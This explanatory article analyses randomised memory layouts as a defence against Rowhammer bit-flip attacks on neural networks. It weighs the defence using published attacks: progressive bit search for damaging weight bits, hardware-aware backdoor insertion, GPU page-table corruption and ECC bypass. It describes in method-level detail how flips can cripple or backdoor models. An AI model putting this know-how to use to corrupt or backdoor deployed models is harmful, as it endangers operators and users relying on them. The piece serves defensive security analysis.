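# Randomising the memory layout of AI models and their code as a defence against targeted faults

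## How memory faults become attacks on AI models

Layout randomisation defends AI models against attackers who can flip single bits in a computer's memory. It puts the model's weights, or the machine instructions that run the model, at random, secret positions. The attacker can still flip a bit at a chosen place in memory, but no longer knows which weight or instruction that bit belongs to. The idea comes from address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which operating systems use to hide where a program's memory regions begin.

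Bit-flip attacks use a hardware fault to change stored bits of a model or its code. The attacker needs no software bug and no permission to write to that memory.

### A model in memory

Memory is a long sequence of bytes, each with eight bits and a numeric address. Most of the memory a neural network uses holds its weights, the numbers that are set during training and multiplied with the network's inputs. A quantised model stores each weight as a small integer, often in a single byte. Other models use 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers. The instructions that carry out the multiplication are also stored as bytes, and the memory chip handles them the same way as weights.

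Operating systems allocate memory in pages, which are fixed-size blocks, usually of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes, or 32,768 bits). A lookup structure called the page table records where each page of a program is in physical memory. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on ResNet-20, a small image classifier whose weights fill 66 pages when stored as 8-bit numbers and 265 pages when stored as 32-bit numbers.

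A byte's page offset is its position within its page. An operating system can put a page almost anywhere in physical memory, but the bytes inside the page stay in the same order. Anyone with a copy of a public model therefore knows which weight is at, for example, offset 1,000 of the twelfth page on every machine that loads the file in the ordinary way. Graphics cards (GPUs), which run most neural networks, have their own memory and page tables. Nvidia's GPUs use pages of 4 KB, 64 KB and 2 MB.

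### Rowhammer

Dynamic memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes each row, typically every 64 milliseconds in a desktop computer. To read a bit, the chip must activate the whole row that contains it, which slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. If a program activates the same rows often enough between refreshes, some capacitors in the neighbouring rows lose their charge and their bits flip.

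In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker only reads memory they are allowed to read, but the damage appears in a neighbouring row that may belong to somebody else. Checks on write permission don't stop the attack because the attacker never writes to the victim's page.

The effect has grown as memory cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory measurements in which the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4. Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect frequently activated rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that bypass them.

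Only some memory cells are flippable, because small variations in manufacturing make them weaker than the rest. Their positions differ from one module to the next, even between modules of the same make, but don't change once a module is made. Each flip is either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

For a chosen-bit fault, a flip at the exact bit the attacker selected, three things have to come together:

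- The attacker knows which bit of the model or its code is worth flipping, which in most published attacks presupposes a copy of the model.
- The memory has a flippable cell that flips in the required direction.
- The page with that bit lies in physical memory so that the bit falls exactly on the cell.

Published attacks meet the last condition by influencing which physical page the operating system or the GPU driver gives to the victim. Layout randomisation hides from the attacker what the vulnerable cells store, but it does not make the cells any less vulnerable.

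### Why a few flips are enough

The damage from a flip depends first on the bit's place within its number. An 8-bit weight has the value

w = Δ · (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀),

where the b's are its bits and Δ is a scale factor that all weights of a layer share. Take a weight that holds the integer 5. A flip of the lowest bit makes it 4, which hardly matters. A flip of the highest bit makes it −123. Floating-point numbers are more fragile still, because some of their bits encode an exponent: in the 16-bit format, a flip of the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

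The damage also depends on which weight changes. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced the progressive bit search, a method for finding the most damaging bits to flip, and much of the later literature builds on it. The search starts from the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. By the formula above, the gradient for a single bit bᵢ is the weight's gradient times 2ⁱ·Δ, or times −128·Δ for the highest bit.

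Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 should raise the loss if the bit's gradient is positive, and flipping it from 1 to 0 should raise the loss if the gradient is negative. One pass through the network therefore gives a score for every bit in it.

The score is only an estimate, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and flipping a high bit is a large change. Rakin and colleagues therefore test the best-scoring bit in each layer by flipping it, measuring the loss and undoing the flip. They then reapply the flip that raised the loss most and repeat the process.

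In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million weight bits, 13 such flips cut accuracy on the ImageNet test images from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 kinds of object. The larger ResNet-50 needed 11 flips out of 204 million bits, and the older AlexNet needed 17 out of 489 million. The search used a sample of 256 images and no training data.

Rakin and colleagues also flipped 100 random bits of the quantised ResNet-18, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Any defence by randomisation depends on 13 well-placed flips doing more damage than 100 random ones. However, the comparison covers only one 8-bit image classifier. In the floating-point version of the same network, flipping the top exponent bit of a single random weight was enough to break it. The experiment also ran entirely in software, and the researchers did not check whether a real memory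 module could flip the bits the search picked.

### What the attacker is after

The 2019 attack was untargeted: it lowered overall accuracy until the model was useless. A targeted attack forces particular wrong outputs and leaves the rest alone. A common form is the backdoor, in which the model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. An operator notices a collapsed model quickly. A backdoor can go unnoticed for as long as the altered copy stays in memory. (Many papers speak of "targeted" bit flips when they mean flips at a chosen position. Here the word refers only to the goal.)

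Attackers can pursue either goal by changing the weights, which hold what the network has learned, or the code that computes with them. For instance, they can alter a jump instruction so that the program skips a step. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changed one branch in the graphics card's in-memory copy of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. Because the models shared this library, the change reduced accuracy across them, from as much as 80% to 0%.

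They first flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which gave them read and write access to all of the card's memory. They then changed that branch instruction with an ordinary write instead of hammering it directly. An attacker with this access no longer needs to flip chosen bits in the model, and can also read where everything is stored.

### Graphics cards, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, GPUHammer became the first paper to show Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues found only eight bit flips in four banks (subdivisions of a memory chip) of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. One flip was enough to cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by between 56% and 80%, because it could fall on the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight.

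GDDRHammer by Hu and colleagues, GeForge by Wan and colleagues, and GPUBreach followed in April 2026. All three corrupt GPU page tables and can give the attacker control of the host computer. GPUBreach can do this even when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can access, is switched on. The other two need it off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on the RTX A6000, a workstation card. These were the only cards known to be vulnerable at that stage, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw*.

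GPUThor, made public in August 2026, moved the numbers by orders of magnitude. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, obtained up to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer and found them on three further cards. Their comparison, with error correction switched off throughout, looks like this:

| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
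| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |

The last column is an extrapolation from the counts per bank, and both GPUHammer and GPUThor hammered only four banks on each card. Even so, the order of magnitude matches that of attacks on ordinary DDR4 memory, where the best published figure is about 550,000 flips per gigabyte. For the attacker, more flips mostly mean more choice of which bits to change. An attacker with only two flippable cells in a bank has to get a useful bit stored in one of them, but with 14,000 there is a fair chance that a suitable cell exists for whatever bit the attacker wants to flip.

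It is less clear whether other cards are vulnerable. All four GPUThor cards belong to one Nvidia generation (Ampere) and use one type of memory (GDDR6). The same patterns produced no flips on a mobile RTX 3080, an A10, an L4, an L40, an RTX 4090, several workstation cards of the newer Ada generation, or an A30. Of these, only the A30 has HBM, the stacked memory used in data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100. Lin and colleagues leave open whether these cards are immune or just need better patterns. Laboratory tests with dedicated equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips, but nobody in this line of research has yet flipped a bit on an HBM card from a program running on it.

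The attacker must also be able to run code on the victim's card, either as another tenant or through an untrusted program on the same workstation. These attacks therefore don't work against a model served on hardware that nobody else can use.

### Error-correcting memory

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised switching on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores a few check bits alongside the data. Lin and colleagues inferred from the error behaviour in the GPUThor experiments that these cards use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in such a group flips, the hardware repairs it. If two flip, the hardware detects the error but cannot repair it, and the card stops. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip, in which case the hardware wrongly changes a fourth bit and continues with corrupted data.

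ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows the card by up to 10%, so not everyone uses it. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out cards of this kind with ECC off by default.

At 16 flips per gigabyte, two flips practically never occur in the same 16 bytes, so ECC was sufficient. They do occur at GPUThor's rates. With ECC off, the four cards together showed 387 groups with two flips and two with three. With ECC on, which the researchers could test only on their own RTX A6000, they recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption across four banks. That is roughly one crash an hour, each requiring a reset. They also gained full control of the host with ECC on, after about four days of preparation. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) therefore presented ECC as defeated.

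That verdict is too strong for attacks on weights. At one silent corruption in several days of hammering, an attacker would struggle to change a dozen particular weights unnoticed, and ECC still corrects or detects nearly all other errors. But GPUThor did show that ECC doesn't reliably keep an attacker from taking over the machine, after which they can change the model with ordinary writes.

### Attacks fitted to one memory module

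The 2019 search started from the model and did not account for the limits of the hardware. In practice, hammering a row flips all of its flippable cells, not only the one the attacker wants. Roy and colleagues measured the effects on three DDR4 modules in a desktop computer. Of the roughly 262,000 pages they profiled on each module, 7.1% contained reproducible flips on the SK Hynix, 36.7% on the Micron and 60.9% on the Samsung. OneFlip, a 2025 backdoor attack that needs to flip only one chosen bit, worked well on the SK Hynix module. On the Samsung module, the accompanying flips reduced its success rate on ResNet-20 to 66.7% and the model's normal accuracy to 64.2%.

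ROBBIN reverses the order, and the attacker starts by mapping the module's flippable cells. For each page of the model, the attacker then uses a gradient score to estimate which physical page would strengthen the backdoor most if all of its flips occurred together, so the choice takes side effects into account. The attacker tests the most promising pairings by running the altered model. On all three modules, the backdoor worked on about 90% of triggered images, while accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. For the 8-bit ResNet-20, this took between 70 and 86 flips, spread over 13 to 16 pages.

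The bit flips explain only part of the 90% success rate. When Roy and colleagues kept the model off the vulnerable pages of the Micron module, so that no weights changed, the trigger patch alone still produced the attacker's chosen answer in 62% of cases for the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% for the 32-bit one. The flips therefore added roughly 30 to 40 percentage points, which is still a large effect for fewer than a hundred bits.

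*BridgeHammer* (2026) describes a second attack of the same kind, on memory that a processor shares with its built-in graphics unit. Its fault map lists every flip by physical page, bit offset within the 4 KiB page, and direction. To use the map, the attacker must also know which weight bit sits at each of those offsets, and can learn this from an unmodified model file.

Roy and colleagues made a comparison that bears on this dependence. As a lower bound for their method, they assigned model pages to physical pages at random, and the attack could not exceed 50% success without ruining normal accuracy. The comparison moved whole pages but kept the order of the bytes inside them, and no attacker was trying to adapt, so it did not test a defence.

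## How an unknown layout turns a chosen fault into a random one

If the defender has shuffled a model's bits at random, each bit is equally likely to be in the flippable cell that the attacker picks. Flipping that cell then has the same effect as flipping a random bit in the model.

The defence works only if the attacker does not know the layout and a random fault rarely does harm. An attacker who learns the layout can work out where the wanted bit has moved and target the cell there, however well the model tolerates random faults. If random faults often break the model, keeping the layout secret does not help.

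Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) state both assumptions openly in their paper on *ObfusBFA*, a defence that inserts dummy operations at random places in weights and code. Their attacker knows the original model, including its weights and training data, as well as the software libraries, the compiler settings and how the defence works. The attacker lacks only the random numbers the defender drew and the resulting transformed model.

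### The odds of hitting a vulnerable bit

Suppose a model has N bits, of which V are vulnerable. A random flip hits a vulnerable bit with probability V/N and misses with probability 1 − V/N. If the attacker makes k such flips, they all miss with probability (1 − V/N)^k, so the chance that at least one hits is

P = 1 − (1 − V/N)^k.

(The formula treats the flips as independent. Strictly they are not, since the attacker won't flip the same bit twice, but with millions of bits the difference is negligible.)

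A model with 10 million 8-bit weights has N = 80 million bits. Suppose V is 0.01% of N, or 8,000 bits. An attacker who flips 20 bits without knowing the layout has about a 0.2% chance (1 − 0.9999^20) of hitting at least one vulnerable bit, and would need about 6,900 random flips for an even chance. An attacker who knows the layout could hit a vulnerable bit with each of the 20 flips.

The result depends heavily on the share of vulnerable bits:

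| Share of bits that are vulnerable | 20 flips | 100 flips | 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The last column of the table is now plausible. At the flip rate that GPUThor reached on the RTX A6000, the memory holding a model of this size would contain about 1,100 flippable cells. Even in the row most favourable to the attacker, flipping them all would give roughly a one-in-ten chance of hitting a vulnerable bit.

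The 0.01% is Yan and colleagues' upper bound on the share of vulnerable bits. They rely on an earlier experiment by others for weights, but ran their own for code. They reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a widely used library of matrix routines, one at a time while ResNet-50 ran on it. Only 85 reversals lowered accuracy, and another 148 caused a crash or a timeout. That is a tiny share of the library's bits, but they tested only jumps, so other instructions could add to V.

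Other ways of counting give a larger share of vulnerable bits. *SANAI* (2026), which describes a defence based on check bits, scored every weight of a ResNet-18 by the damage an attack could do through it and found the damage concentrated in the top 1% of weights. If every bit of those weights counted as vulnerable, 20 random flips would have an 18% chance of hitting at least one. That is too pessimistic, because the damage falls geometrically from the highest bit of a weight to the lowest. Counting only the highest bit of each of these 8-bit weights lowers the chance to 2.5%. The answer therefore varies by a factor of almost a hundred, depending on which bits count as vulnerable.

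Hitting a vulnerable bit also doesn't guarantee a successful attack, so the formula overstates the danger in this respect. The 2019 progressive bit search needed 13 flips that worked together to ruin its ResNet-18, and a random hit on one vulnerable bit may reduce accuracy without ruining the model.

In another respect, the calculation understates the danger, because it assumes that a flip can land anywhere in the model. Most practical defences shift the contents of memory by a limited distance instead of shuffling all of it. A flip aimed at a vulnerable bit then lands near it, often in the same layer, so the chance of a hit depends on the share of nearby bits that are vulnerable. In the *SANAI* experiment, the layers with the most damaging weights made up 24.8% of the model. If all 8,000 vulnerable bits of the earlier example were in such a quarter, and no shift carried a flip out of it,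 the probability for 20 flips would rise from 0.2% to 0.8%. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from random flips was concentrated in the small tensors that a quantised model keeps in high-precision 32-bit form, and the probability could rise much further there.

### How large the secret is

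An attacker who knows about the defence will guess where the target has moved rather than flip bits at random. If the target can be at any of S equally likely positions, one guess succeeds with probability 1/S. Engineers usually state the size of such a secret in bits. For example, 8 random bits give 2^8, or 256, positions.

Few attackers will stop at one guess. PaX, the Linux security project that introduced ASLR, worked out the probability that at least one of x attempts succeeds when there are S possible positions. If the defender draws a new layout after every attempt, the probability is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^x. If the layout stays the same, the attacker can rule out each failed guess, and the probability is x/S. With 256 positions, the probability of success within 64 attempts is 22% with redrawing and 25% without. Within 256 attempts, it is 63% with redrawing and 100% without. Redrawing therefore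 helps modestly against plain guessing, but a small S remains a problem however often the defender redraws.

PaX relied on crashes to keep the number of attempts low. A program that jumps to a wrong address usually crashes, and an operator who watches for crashes can react after the first few. Model weights mostly lack this safeguard because a misplaced flip usually has no visible effect. The two assumptions therefore conflict, since the better a model tolerates random faults, the more wrong guesses an attacker can make unnoticed.

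Many attacks must hit several bits at once, and their chance of success then depends on whether the targets shift independently, as well as on how many positions each can take. If r targets each shift independently over S positions, the attacker must guess every shift correctly, which happens with probability S^−r. If all the targets share one shift, a single correct guess locates them all, so the probability stays at 1/S.

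The attack on ResNet-18 has 13 targets. If each target is shifted independently by 0 to 15 bytes, so that S is 16, the attacker succeeds with probability 16^−13, or about 2 in 10^16. If all the targets share one shift, the probability is 1 in 16. To give the same protection as the independent shifts, a single shift would need 16^13 possible positions, which at one byte each means up to 4.5 million gigabytes of padding. The 13 independent shifts need at most 195 bytes, because each one multiplies the number of possible layouts by 16 but adds no more than 15 bytes of padding.

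Padding also moves everything after it, so a target's displacement is the sum of all the shifts before it. The calculation still holds if the defender draws at least one new shift between each target and the next, because an attacker who knows how far one target has moved still faces S possibilities for the next. Two targets with no new shift between them move together, so they count as one.

Independent shifts help much less when a single hit is enough. One flip was enough to cripple each of the classifiers in the GPUHammer experiments, and in code one altered jump can be enough. If hitting any one of 13 targets is enough, and the attacker makes one guess at each, with 16 possible positions per target, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (15/16)^13, or 57%. A shared shift would be worse for the defender, because the attacker could guess a different shift at each target and so test 13 of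 the 16 possibilities at once.

The positions are also not always equally likely, so an attacker's best chance with a single guess is the probability of the most likely position. When two shifts of 0 to 15 bytes precede a target, its total displacement can take 31 values. As with the sum of two dice, the middle value is the most common: a displacement of 15 comes up once in 16 draws and a displacement of 0 only once in 256. An attacker who guesses 15 therefore succeeds as often as if there had been only one shift.

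Alignment shrinks the secret further. Compilers commonly start functions at multiples of 16 bytes, which processors can fetch efficiently. Padding inside one function then moves the functions after it in steps of 16 bytes, and a 4 KiB page has only 256 such steps. In the OpenBLAS builds that Yan and colleagues tested with a C++ program, the padding enlarged the library by between 4 and 47 KB. At 16 bytes per step, these sizes suggest a few hundred to a few thousand positions for a function near the end, or very roughly 8 to 12 bits, and fewer for functions near the beginning. Yan and colleagues give no figure for S in their security analysis. They did test attackers who also flipped bits in a small range around each expected position, and these attackers did not lower accuracy in the code experiments.

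### Why ASLR is too coarse

The operating system may already keep positions secret through address space layout randomisation (ASLR). PaX published ASLR in July 2001 as a patch for the Linux kernel, and the major operating systems have since adopted some form of it.

ASLR defends against a different attack. Someone who exploits a software bug to take over a program often wants to redirect it to useful code already in memory, such as a library function, and needs that code's address to do so. ASLR changes the address on each run. Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* describes the current Linux version, in which a program's libraries, memory-mapped files and stack (the area for short-lived variables) start at new addresses each time the program runs.

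The original PaX design divided a program's memory into three groups: the program itself and its heap (the area for long-lived data), the libraries and mapped files, and the stack. Each group had its own random shift, with 16, 16 and 24 random bits respectively on the 32-bit PCs of the time. Because the shifts were independent, an attacker who needed addresses from all three groups had to guess 56 bits at once.

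Within a group, however, everything moves together. *Oreo* (2024), a proposal to strengthen ASLR, describes the same principle in coarse-grained ASLR, where one secret offset shifts the whole region of valid addresses. According to a commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, PaX did not draw a separate random shift for every file because doing so would fragment the free address space, and because an attacker in practice needs the address of only one library.

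Linux's ASLR has sometimes provided less randomness than it nominally should. *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLRS Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems* (2016) lists a flaw that halved the randomness for mapped files and another that cut it by 87.5% on AMD's Bulldozer processors. A change in Linux 5.18 (2022) placed many mapped files larger than 2 MiB at multiples of 2 MiB, which reduced the number of random address bits from 28 to 19 on 64-bit systems.

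Even 28 random bits would not help against bit-flip attacks, though, because ASLR shifts these regions by whole pages. PaX's description of its randomisation of mapped files lists the affected address bits as 12 to 27, counting from zero. The lowest 12 bits never change because they give the position within a 4,096-byte (2^12) page.

Consider the byte at offset 1,000 of a model file's twelfth page, which is byte 46,056 of the file. If the operating system loads the file at address 4,096·m, with m drawn at random, the byte is at

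4,096·m + 46,056 = 4,096·(m + 11) + 1,000.

The byte stays at offset 1,000 of its page whatever m is, surrounded by the same bytes as before. Sixteen random bits give 65,536 possible values of m, but S is 1 for the page offset.

ASLR also randomises the wrong kind of address. It changes the virtual addresses a program uses, whereas Rowhammer acts on physical memory. The attack depends on which physical page receives the twelfth page of the file, not on the virtual address the program uses to access it.

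Yan and colleagues make this argument and point to earlier Rowhammer attacks that flipped the desired bits with ASLR on. Abumandour and colleagues have since confirmed it for neural networks on a system with current software. Their victim program copied its weights to the heap, and ASLR changed the heap pages at every start. But the program requested memory in an order that depended only on the shapes and types of its arrays, so the attacker could predict which request would receive which page. The median attack reduced each of four language models to chance accuracy.

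The stack is a partial exception. PaX randomised its address from bit 4 upwards, so its contents move within a page in steps of 16 bytes. Even there, the randomness can help the attacker. *Mayhem* (2023), an attack on stack variables, starts from a flippable cell at a fixed offset, and each restart of the victim program may move the target onto that cell. By the PaX formula, with 256 equally likely offsets, about 177 restarts give an even chance of a match. A defender who redraws the layout at every restart should therefore not let an attacker trigger restarts at will. Model weights normally sit in mapped files or on the heap, where they do not get this shift.

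To help against chosen-bit faults, a shift must change what lies at a given page offset. If the defender inserts 100 bytes at the start of the model file, the byte at offset 1,000 moves to offset 1,100, and the last 100 bytes of every page move into the next. A map that pairs flippable cells with the original weights is then wrong. If the defender instead inserts 4,096 bytes, a full page, each page's contents move to the next page in the file. Every byte keeps its offset within the page, so the attacker only has to adjust the page numbers.

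*Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) distinguishes fine-grained ASLR, which randomises the order of functions, variables and constants below the level of pages, from the coarse-grained ASLR that all modern operating systems use. Layout randomisation for AI models extends the fine-grained kind to weights.

### Is it security through obscurity?

A defence that depends on hiding where things are is likely to be criticised as "security through obscurity", engineers' disapproving term for systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work.

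The charge rests on Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six rules for a good military cipher system, the second of which is that it must cause no trouble if the enemy steals the system. In modern terms, the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*). Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas also concludes from the second and third rules that every secret is a point where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

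Yan and colleagues claim to meet this standard. They assume that the attacker knows their algorithms and the kinds of dummy operation they use, and they compare the random numbers that determine a layout to a cryptographic key. They are right on this point, because publishing the method does not reveal anyone's layout, two copies of the same model can have different layouts, and the defender can replace a layout within seconds. The charge of obscurity is therefore unfair here, though it would be fair against a defender who used one fixed, unpublished rearrangement for every copy.

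The random draw is weaker protection than a cryptographic key. Keys in common use have 128 or 256 bits, which gives too many possibilities for anyone to try them all. A single target with 8 bits of uncertainty has only 256 possible positions. Rowhammer is slow, but at one guess a minute an attacker could try every position in a little over four hours. The whole layout has far more randomness than that because it contains many separate shifts. But the attacker only has to guess the part that affects the bits they want, whereas they would need the whole key to break a cipher.

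Unlike a key generator, a layout generator usually doesn't make every outcome equally likely. Summed shifts bunch together, and *ObfusBFA* always inserts dummy operations at the elements it has marked as vulnerable, but elsewhere only with a lower, preset probability. An attacker with the original model can compute much the same list of vulnerable elements. The defence also rejects any layout that puts a vulnerable bit at an address that was vulnerable in the original. An attacker who ignores the defence will therefore miss every listed bit, but one who knows this rule can exclude the old addresses from the start.

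There is neither a proof that a randomised layout is hard to discover nor a long record of failed attempts to discover one. Widely used ciphers mostly lack an absolute proof of security too, but decades of public attempts have found no practical shortcut that comes close to breaking them. Yan and colleagues correctly argue that the attacker cannot predict the random numbers, but their argument does not cover an attacker who observes the numbers' effects, for example on running time. Even a perfectly hidden layout would not give the guarantee of a cipher. Decrypting with a wrong key yields nothing useful, whereas a flip at a wrong position still changes a bit of the model and is usually harmless only because vulnerable bits are rare.

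A partial leak weakens a randomised layout more than it weakens a cryptographic key. Derya, Tol and Sunar (2024), in *FAULT+PROBE*, used Rowhammer to read 256-bit signing keys from memory at an average of 22 bits an hour. After an hour at that rate, an attacker would still lack about 234 bits. But an attacker who learns 4 bits of an 8-bit displacement has only 16 positions left to try, and everything else that shares that displacement becomes easier to find.

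## Randomising the layout of model weights

A program cannot move a single weight in isolation, because the computation reads each weight from a fixed position in its array. A defender can either insert extra elements that shift the real weights without changing the result, as Yan and colleagues do in *ObfusBFA*, or reorder a layer's neurons and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, as two older defences do.

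### Moving weights without changing the output

Take two consecutive layers of a network. The first multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₁ and passes each result through an activation function σ. The second multiplies what comes out by W₂:

y = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x).

The formula leaves out biases, the constants that most layers also add. Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights.

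A dummy neuron adds a row r to W₁ and a column c to W₂, so the output becomes

y = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x) + c · σ(r · x).

If r is all zeros, the extra term is c · σ(0), which is zero if the activation function maps zero to zero, as the common functions ReLU and GELU do. The sigmoid function maps zero to 0.5, so the outgoing weights c would have to be zero instead. Many image classifiers also use batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each neuron's value before the activation. The defender must then choose the dummy neuron's shift so that zero stays zero.

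A dummy identity layer goes between two existing layers. Its weight matrix is the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it changes nothing. But a layer normally ends with an activation, which the signal now passes twice:

σ(I · σ(W₁ · x)) = σ(σ(W₁ · x)).

This equals the original σ(W₁ · x) only if applying the activation a second time has no effect. That is true of ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. But GELU turns 1 into 0.84 and, on a second pass, 0.84 into 0.67, so for a model with GELU the defender has to leave out the dummy layer's own activation.

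Reordering neurons needs no dummies. If P is a matrix that permutes the neurons, and Pᵀ undoes the permutation, then

W₂Pᵀ · σ(PW₁ · x) = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x),

because the activation treats every neuron alike and does not care about their order.

A tiny network shows what this does to memory. It has two inputs, two neurons in layer 1 and one output. The weights a and b belong to the first neuron, c and d to the second, and e and f connect the two neurons to the output. Each weight takes one byte, and the layers follow each other without a gap:

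| Layout | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a | b | c | d | e | f | | | |
| Zero neuron placed first | 0 | 0 | a | b | c | d | 0 | e | f |
| Zero neuron placed second | a | b | 0 | 0 | c | d | e | 0 | f |
| Zero neuron placed last | a | b | c | d | 0 | 0 | e | f | 0 |
| Neurons swapped | c | d | a | b | f | e | | | |

Suppose the attacker wants to change e and aims at byte 4. Placing the zero neuron first moves e to byte 7, because the neuron's incoming weights add two bytes before e and its outgoing weight adds one, so the flip hits c instead.

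But c is a live weight, so the flip still changes the model. Dummies make up a much smaller share of the bytes in a real network than in this example, so nearly every misplaced flip lands on a live weight. The dummies help mainly by moving the target away from where the flip lands.

The table also shows that some positions can be more likely than others. If the defender inserts one zero neuron at a random place, e ends up at byte 6 in two cases out of three. An attacker who knows this and aims at byte 6 is much more likely to hit e than one who treats all nine bytes as equally likely.

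### How ObfusBFA chooses a layout

The pipeline first searches for vulnerable weights by ranking them by the size of their gradients. Within one layer, this gives nearly the same ranking as the progressive bit search, which scores a weight's highest bit in proportion to the weight's gradient. However, the pipeline's search does not retest its candidates by flipping them and measuring the loss.

Algorithm 1 in the paper then draws a pattern of dummy neurons and layers, placing them most densely around the vulnerable weights. It calculates where each vulnerable weight would lie and rejects the layout if any would occupy an address that previously held a vulnerable weight. Without this check, a bit flip aimed at one vulnerable weight could hit another that had moved into its place.

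Adding one zero neuron to the tiny network may not be enough to pass the check. Suppose c and e are both vulnerable, so the old addresses are bytes 2 and 4. A zero neuron placed first or second moves c to byte 4, where e used to be, and one placed last leaves c at byte 2. All three layouts fail, so the defender needs more zero neurons. Placing two at the front moves c to byte 6 and e to byte 10, and this layout passes.

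Finally, a loader applies the accepted pattern when it puts the model into memory.

Every step after the first depends on the list of vulnerable weights, and using a gradient is only one way to compile it. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) identifies dangerous sign bits without any data or optimisation, and its attack largely or fully bypassed the existing defences it was tested against. Protecting the weights ranked highest by the same method also defended against the progressive bit search, provided that enough weights were protected. On ResNet-18, the progressive bit search reduced accuracy by about 89% without protection, by 59% when the top 100 weights were protected, and not at all when about 100,000 were protected, or 1% of the model.

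The two rankings therefore overlap, but a short list misses many of the weights an attacker can use. An incomplete list weakens ObfusBFA less than it weakens a defence that guards only the listed weights, because a dummy moves everything stored after it, including weights the search missed. But the re-check's guarantee does not cover those missed weights, and any that have no dummy stored before them do not move.

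### What a flip does to a dummy

A single bit flip in the weights of an all-zero neuron has no effect on the next layer, provided the activation function maps zero to zero. If the flip changes an incoming weight, the outgoing weights still multiply whatever the neuron produces by zero. If it changes an outgoing weight, the neuron's own value is still zero. A fault therefore needs at least two flips, one in an incoming weight and one in an outgoing weight, to have an effect. With a sigmoid, which maps zero to one half, a single flipped outgoing weight adds half its new value to the next layer.

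An identity layer is much more sensitive to bit flips, since the whole signal passes through it. If its scale factor Δ is 1/127, it stores a one as the integer 127. Flipping the highest bit turns 127 into −1, which represents about −0.008, so almost none of the signal from the neuron behind that weight gets through.

The zeros are also vulnerable, because they multiply values that the model uses. Flipping the highest bit of a zero turns it into −128, which represents a weight of about −1.008, and the layer then subtracts one neuron's value from another's. An identity layer for 512 neurons adds 512 ones and 261,632 zeros, and an attacker can hit any of them. Such layers enlarge the target they are supposed to hide, so zero neurons are the better choice wherever both would fit.

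### Where the shift arrives

Only shifts that change page offsets help against Rowhammer, and the sizes of common layers limit which offsets are possible. A dummy neuron adds one byte for each of its incoming and outgoing weights. Between layers that are 512 neurons wide, each dummy neuron therefore adds 512 + 512 = 1,024 bytes, a quarter of a page. Anything stored after the two layers can then have only four different page offsets, however many dummy neurons the defender adds there.

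Identity layers do worse because they can leave the weights' page offsets unchanged. A layer of n neurons adds n² weights, which for n = 64 take up 4,096 bytes, exactly one page. Any width that is a multiple of 64 gives a whole number of pages. Unless the layer also stores biases or other small arrays, each later weight then keeps its old page offset and only its page number changes. This layout can pass the re-check in Algorithm 1 because the addresses are new. An attacker would still have to find out how many pages the defender inserted, but the map of flippable cells within the page remains valid. The defender can avoid this with little overhead by also adding a random number of spare bytes.

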